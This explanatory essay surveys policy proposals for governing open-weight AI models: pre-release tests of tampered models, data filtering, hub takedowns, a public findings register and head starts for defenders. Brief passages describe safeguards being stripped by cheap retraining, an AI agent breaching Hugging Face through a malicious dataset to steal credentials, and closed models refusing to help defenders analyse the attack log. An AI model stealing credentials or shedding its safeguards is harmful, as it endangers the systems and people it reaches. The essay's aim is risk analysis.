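After releasing a model, a developer can do little except warn people, so many researchers want the important decisions made earlier. In 2023 Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess how other people might alter a model, as well as how it behaves in their own tests. In practice, a developer would assume that someone will remove the safeguards. If a model refuses to help make a nerve agent but gives good instructions after $1,000 of retraining, the developer should treat it as one that gives them.

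OpenAI did something like this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company delayed the release, trained the model to do malicious tasks and tested the result. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the methods available to developers. It presents its ratings as the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers, who consider full-access audits among the most important methods. In a full-access audit, outside testers get the weights before the release, so they can retrain the model and look for the worst it could do. Testers who can only send the model questions can't do this.

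The other is to filter harmful material out of the training data. AISI helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, and reports that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add after training. Some developers instead try to make a finished model resist retraining, but people can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples. However, filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

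AISI also lists staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches how people use the model before going further. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. The developer can reverse each of these steps more easily than a public release, although a researcher with a downloaded copy could still leak it.

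A developer also has to decide which test results are bad enough to withhold a model. Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID, which he says killed about 30 million. An extra chance of 0.1% a year would give

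0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Greenblatt thinks the increase would be somewhat more than 0.1%. Reaching 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33%, or pandemics deadlier than COVID. He says the estimate is very uncertain.

Greenblatt still advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing these models. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 30%, and thinks open weights reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. His argument depends heavily on that estimate, and he accepts that the benefits would probably not justify the deaths if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, so smaller and less dangerous ones might provide most of the benefit.

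But Greenblatt would find it unacceptable for a company to release such a model without testing it properly for this danger and making a serious effort to reduce it. He guesses that filtering out virology data, or removing that knowledge from the model, might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be.

Even a careful developer may achieve little if its competitors publish similar models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Two already available open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

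OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that gpt-oss added little danger, but the next developer could say the same about its own model. If each developer compares its model only with what is already public, dangerous abilities can spread in small steps, none of which looks alarming.

A fixed threshold that applies to every developer would avoid this. In a statement from July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to tests for biological weapons because a pandemic would harm it too. Anthropic sells closed models, so it might benefit if the tests kept some open ones off the market, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

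The other problem is that developers can't test a model before release against methods that don't exist yet, as the history of Llama 3.1 405B shows. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that later changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody can test beforehand. A developer could allow for this by withholding models that come within some margin of the threshold, but the right margin is hard to know. Few developers would accept one large enough to cover the improvement in Nvidia's derivative of Llama.

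### Whoever controls the use

Some people think this debate puts too much weight on the release. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website builder Drupal, argues in his essay on dri.es that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choice that made the harm possible. He compares AI to driving, where the government sets safety standards for cars, drivers have to pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence.

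One proposal would divide ownership of a finding about GLM-5.3 among several parties. Z.ai would answer for its testing and its decision to release the model. Hugging Face would have to show where the files came from and that nobody had tampered with them. A company that built the model into a coding assistant would decide which systems the assistant could reach and which actions needed a person's approval. A user who attacked a hospital with the model's help would answer for the attack.

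Companies that build products on a model often have more influence over harm than this debate suggests. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command has no effect unless someone has given the model access to the database. If an evaluator warned that a model sometimes ignores restrictions, a company could remove that access the same day without changing the weights.

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) takes a similar view of release. Its signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and argue that more people can find and fix problems in a model when its weights are public. They concede that the developer loses control of the weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the letter doesn't name anyone who should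 deal with those versions. Many of the signatories would be obvious candidates because they develop, host or build on open-weight models.

Other proposals would write the duties down. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model card can inform people but can't divide responsibility between a developer and the people who build on its model. It proposes adding an acceptable-use policy and a licence that makes the policy legally binding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies more on liability, which would fall on companies that deploy altered models, on some hosting platforms and on people who cause foreseeable harm. An advantage of liability is that a company can't avoid it by declining to sign an agreement.

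These proposals work best on parties who can be identified. Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and the same problem affects most duties on users, since someone who downloads a model anonymously to write malware will ignore its acceptable-use policy.

Buytaert could reply that such people are already subject to criminal law and that many of them depend on someone who does have duties. Few people own the hardware to run GLM-5.3, so a criminal may have to rent chips or use an inference host, and either provider could refuse to serve them. Refusals would stop some attackers, but others have already installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud machines.

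He would also make an exception and let a government block a release if it had clear evidence both that the model would make mass-casualty harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was this dangerous, though he thought it was only a matter of time. Even then, the second condition could be hard to meet, because the danger might hardly change if the United States blocked an American model while a Chinese company published a similar one.

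### The hub, after a credible report

Hubs already remove models when they choose to. A stronger proposal would require them to assess every credible finding, then label, gate or remove the model and notify anyone who had downloaded it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, don't propose this requirement, but they suggest how hubs might assess findings.

Their main suggestion is a standard "evidence pack" listing the information a complaint about a model needs. For the nerve agent finding, a pack might include the exact model version, the success rate, how a chemist checked the answers, and a comparison with web search results. The prompts could go to the hub privately. Two moderators with the same pack should then find it easier to agree.

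Gorwa and Veale suggest that scientists could help hubs with the analysis, much as trusted outsiders already help social networks by flagging illegal posts. Hubs could also employ people to search for problematic models instead of waiting for complaints. Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence counts as knowledge under European liability rules if it takes scientific work to verify, so a legal duty would need its own standard of proof.

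A duty to notify people is harder because hubs have only some of the data it would require. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that gating can record who obtained a model. For ungated models, Hugging Face can apparently tell users apart to some extent, since its internal logs let researchers count at most one download per user per day. It could probably email people who had logged in, but it might have only an IP address for the rest.

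Gorwa and Veale call gating closer to "friction theatre" than to real protection, partly because hubs don't verify the contact details that users give. The lack of verification matters less for warnings than for keeping criminals out, because a business that wants to hear about security holes has good reason to give a working address.

A hub could also warn people without knowing who they are. It could put a notice on the page of every model that lists the dangerous model as its base, and the programs that download models from the hub could show the notice before fetching the files. Neither measure would help someone who already has a copy and never goes back to the hub for it.

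One objection is that strict hubs cause people to save more copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before the site could remove them. Civitai later launched Vault, which lets users keep a model after the site deletes it. The creators of Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer hub, designed it to prevent moderation.

The other objection is that hubs are private companies with their own interests. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Many security researchers were angry, because they normally publish such code once a fix is available. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower policy aimed at attacks that use its servers to deliver malware. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could cause similar suspicion.

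Gorwa and Veale propose an appeals process and outside oversight for the hub, which would make its mistakes easier to correct. Displacement to other sites is harder to prevent, although takedowns would still deter many casual users.

### A public body

A government could instead create a body that receives findings from anyone, keeps a register of them and can make others act. No well-known proposal seems to combine all three functions, but several contain parts of the idea. Seger and colleagues want governments to oversee open models and build the capacity to enforce safety measures. Özcan and colleagues suggest that institutes like AISI work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, then turn secret findings into guidance that others can use.

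CAISI and AISI already do some of this work.

| Task | What CAISI and AISI do now | What the new body would need |
|---|---|---|
| Receive findings | They have no well-known form for outsiders | A private channel and a deadline for replying |
| Check findings | They test models of their own choosing | A duty to look into credible reports, including reports on derivatives |
| Keep records | They publish reports on individual models | A register that links each finding to the known copies |
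| Trigger action | They leave it to readers to decide what to do | Legal power to make hubs, hosts and developers respond |

The first three changes would mostly need money and staff, but the last would change the institutes' role. Companies may cooperate with CAISI and AISI partly because the institutes don't punish them, and a developer might be less willing to give early access to a body that could block a model's release. A government could reduce this problem by leaving the tests to the institutes and giving the power to block releases to a separate regulator, as the EU partly does with outside experts and its AI Office.

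The body would have to keep part of the register secret so that attackers couldn't use it to choose a model. It could also collect indirect evidence of misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that companies infer what people are doing with open models from the abuse they can see on comparable closed ones. It also suggests monitoring public derivatives and sharing early warnings, but accepts that these methods would leave much misuse hidden.

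An American or British body could ask a foreign developer such as Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, to repair its safeguards, but it would have little power over the company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that many derivatives also pass through several countries.

The body would have more power over companies in its own country. It could require local inference hosts to put a filter around GLM-5.3 and local hubs to post a warning, even if Z.ai disagreed. People could still download the model from a hub abroad, but businesses would at least get an official warning that would be hard to ignore. An agreement between several countries would reach further. Özcan and colleagues see promise in the international network of safety institutes, but they note that its members have different priorities. Singapore's institute, for example, seems to focus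 more on particular applications than on the most advanced models.

Many people would also distrust a government with this power, since officials could abuse it for political ends. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing appeals to a court would help, but both would be harder when the evidence includes secrets about weapons.

### Defenders, before attackers catch up

The last proposal assumes that dangerous abilities will spread whatever anyone does. If so, a warning is useful mainly because it gives possible victims time to prepare.

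UK AISI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It tested both kinds on 70 short hacking tasks, and for each open model it looked for an earlier closed model that did equally well. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The estimated lag is therefore four to seven months, though the figure for longer attacks comes from fewer tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them.

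The estimate held for the much larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026, though AISI had warned that it might not. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April, and the weights of GLM-5.3, which built almost as many working exploits in Anthropic's tests, came out about 143 days later.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give Mythos Preview to defenders first, writing that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes what about 50 partners did in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

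Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the fixes. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard shows that by 2 November, more than two months after GLM-5.3's release, the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 of them to the people who maintain the software, and 629 of those reported, about 12%, had a known fix.

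Critics doubt that Project Glasswing has achieved as much as Anthropic suggests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. He also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent about the number of fixes. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but he based these criticisms on Anthropic's published data.

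The head start may still have helped, despite the slow fixes. The dashboard covers only open-source projects, while companies like Cloudflare can fix their own code and may do so faster. Some maintainers also release fixes without announcing them. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many have. Giving volunteers money and staff would probably help more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

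Defenders can also use open-weight models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset and took several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside its systems.

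Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that a combination of OpenAI models had driven the intrusion. A closed developer's models were behind the attack and an open model, GLM-5.2, helped the defence, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. If a government had told everyone to delete GLM-5.2 because of its hacking ability, Hugging Face would have lost that help.

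But this was one incident, at a company with plenty of chips and AI experts. Hugging Face itself said the incident wasn't an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic, for example, has a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

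### Whether this works for biology

It is much less clear that defenders could use a head start against biological weapons. The serious software flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, counting only those that get patched. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID vaccines into use.

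The head start could also be shorter. AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. In the August 2025 biology test, gpt-oss almost matched OpenAI's best closed model on the day OpenAI released the weights. This single test of knowledge doesn't prove that the two models would be equally useful in a laboratory, but it gives little reason to expect a gap of several months.

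People who want to build a virus often have to order DNA from a company, which can check the order and the customer. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from models that can help design new weapons. Unlike a vaccine, screening doesn't require knowing which virus an attacker will choose. Governments could start on it before a dangerous model exists, and they may be too late if they wait for an evaluator's warning.

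### Where the proposals conflict

Supporters of these proposals often have different dangers in mind. Takedowns do more against deepfakes than against a single determined attacker, so someone worried about a pandemic will care more about what happens before release. No hub seems to have published how often people searched for a removed model and how many found it elsewhere. Those figures would let outsiders estimate how many users a takedown stops, which could narrow the disagreement.

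They also disagree about whether the lead time is long enough. If defenders can fix the worst flaws in five months, the spread of a model like GLM-5.3 is harmful but manageable, and strict limits on release may do more harm than good. Based on the Glasswing figures, five months seems to have been enough for some large companies to fix many flaws, but not for most of the open-source projects that got reports. A delay before release would give those projects more time, so people who want to rely on defenders still have a reason to support staged release.

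Duties on known parties can affect people nobody can identify, as long as those people still need something from a known party. A would-be bioterrorist may need DNA from a company that screens orders, and a hacker without suitable hardware may need to rent it. But a hacker who has a copy of GLM-5.3 and enough chips to run it needs nothing more from Z.ai, Hugging Face or an inference host. The hospital he attacks can still protect itself by installing a patch beforehand, if someone has written one.
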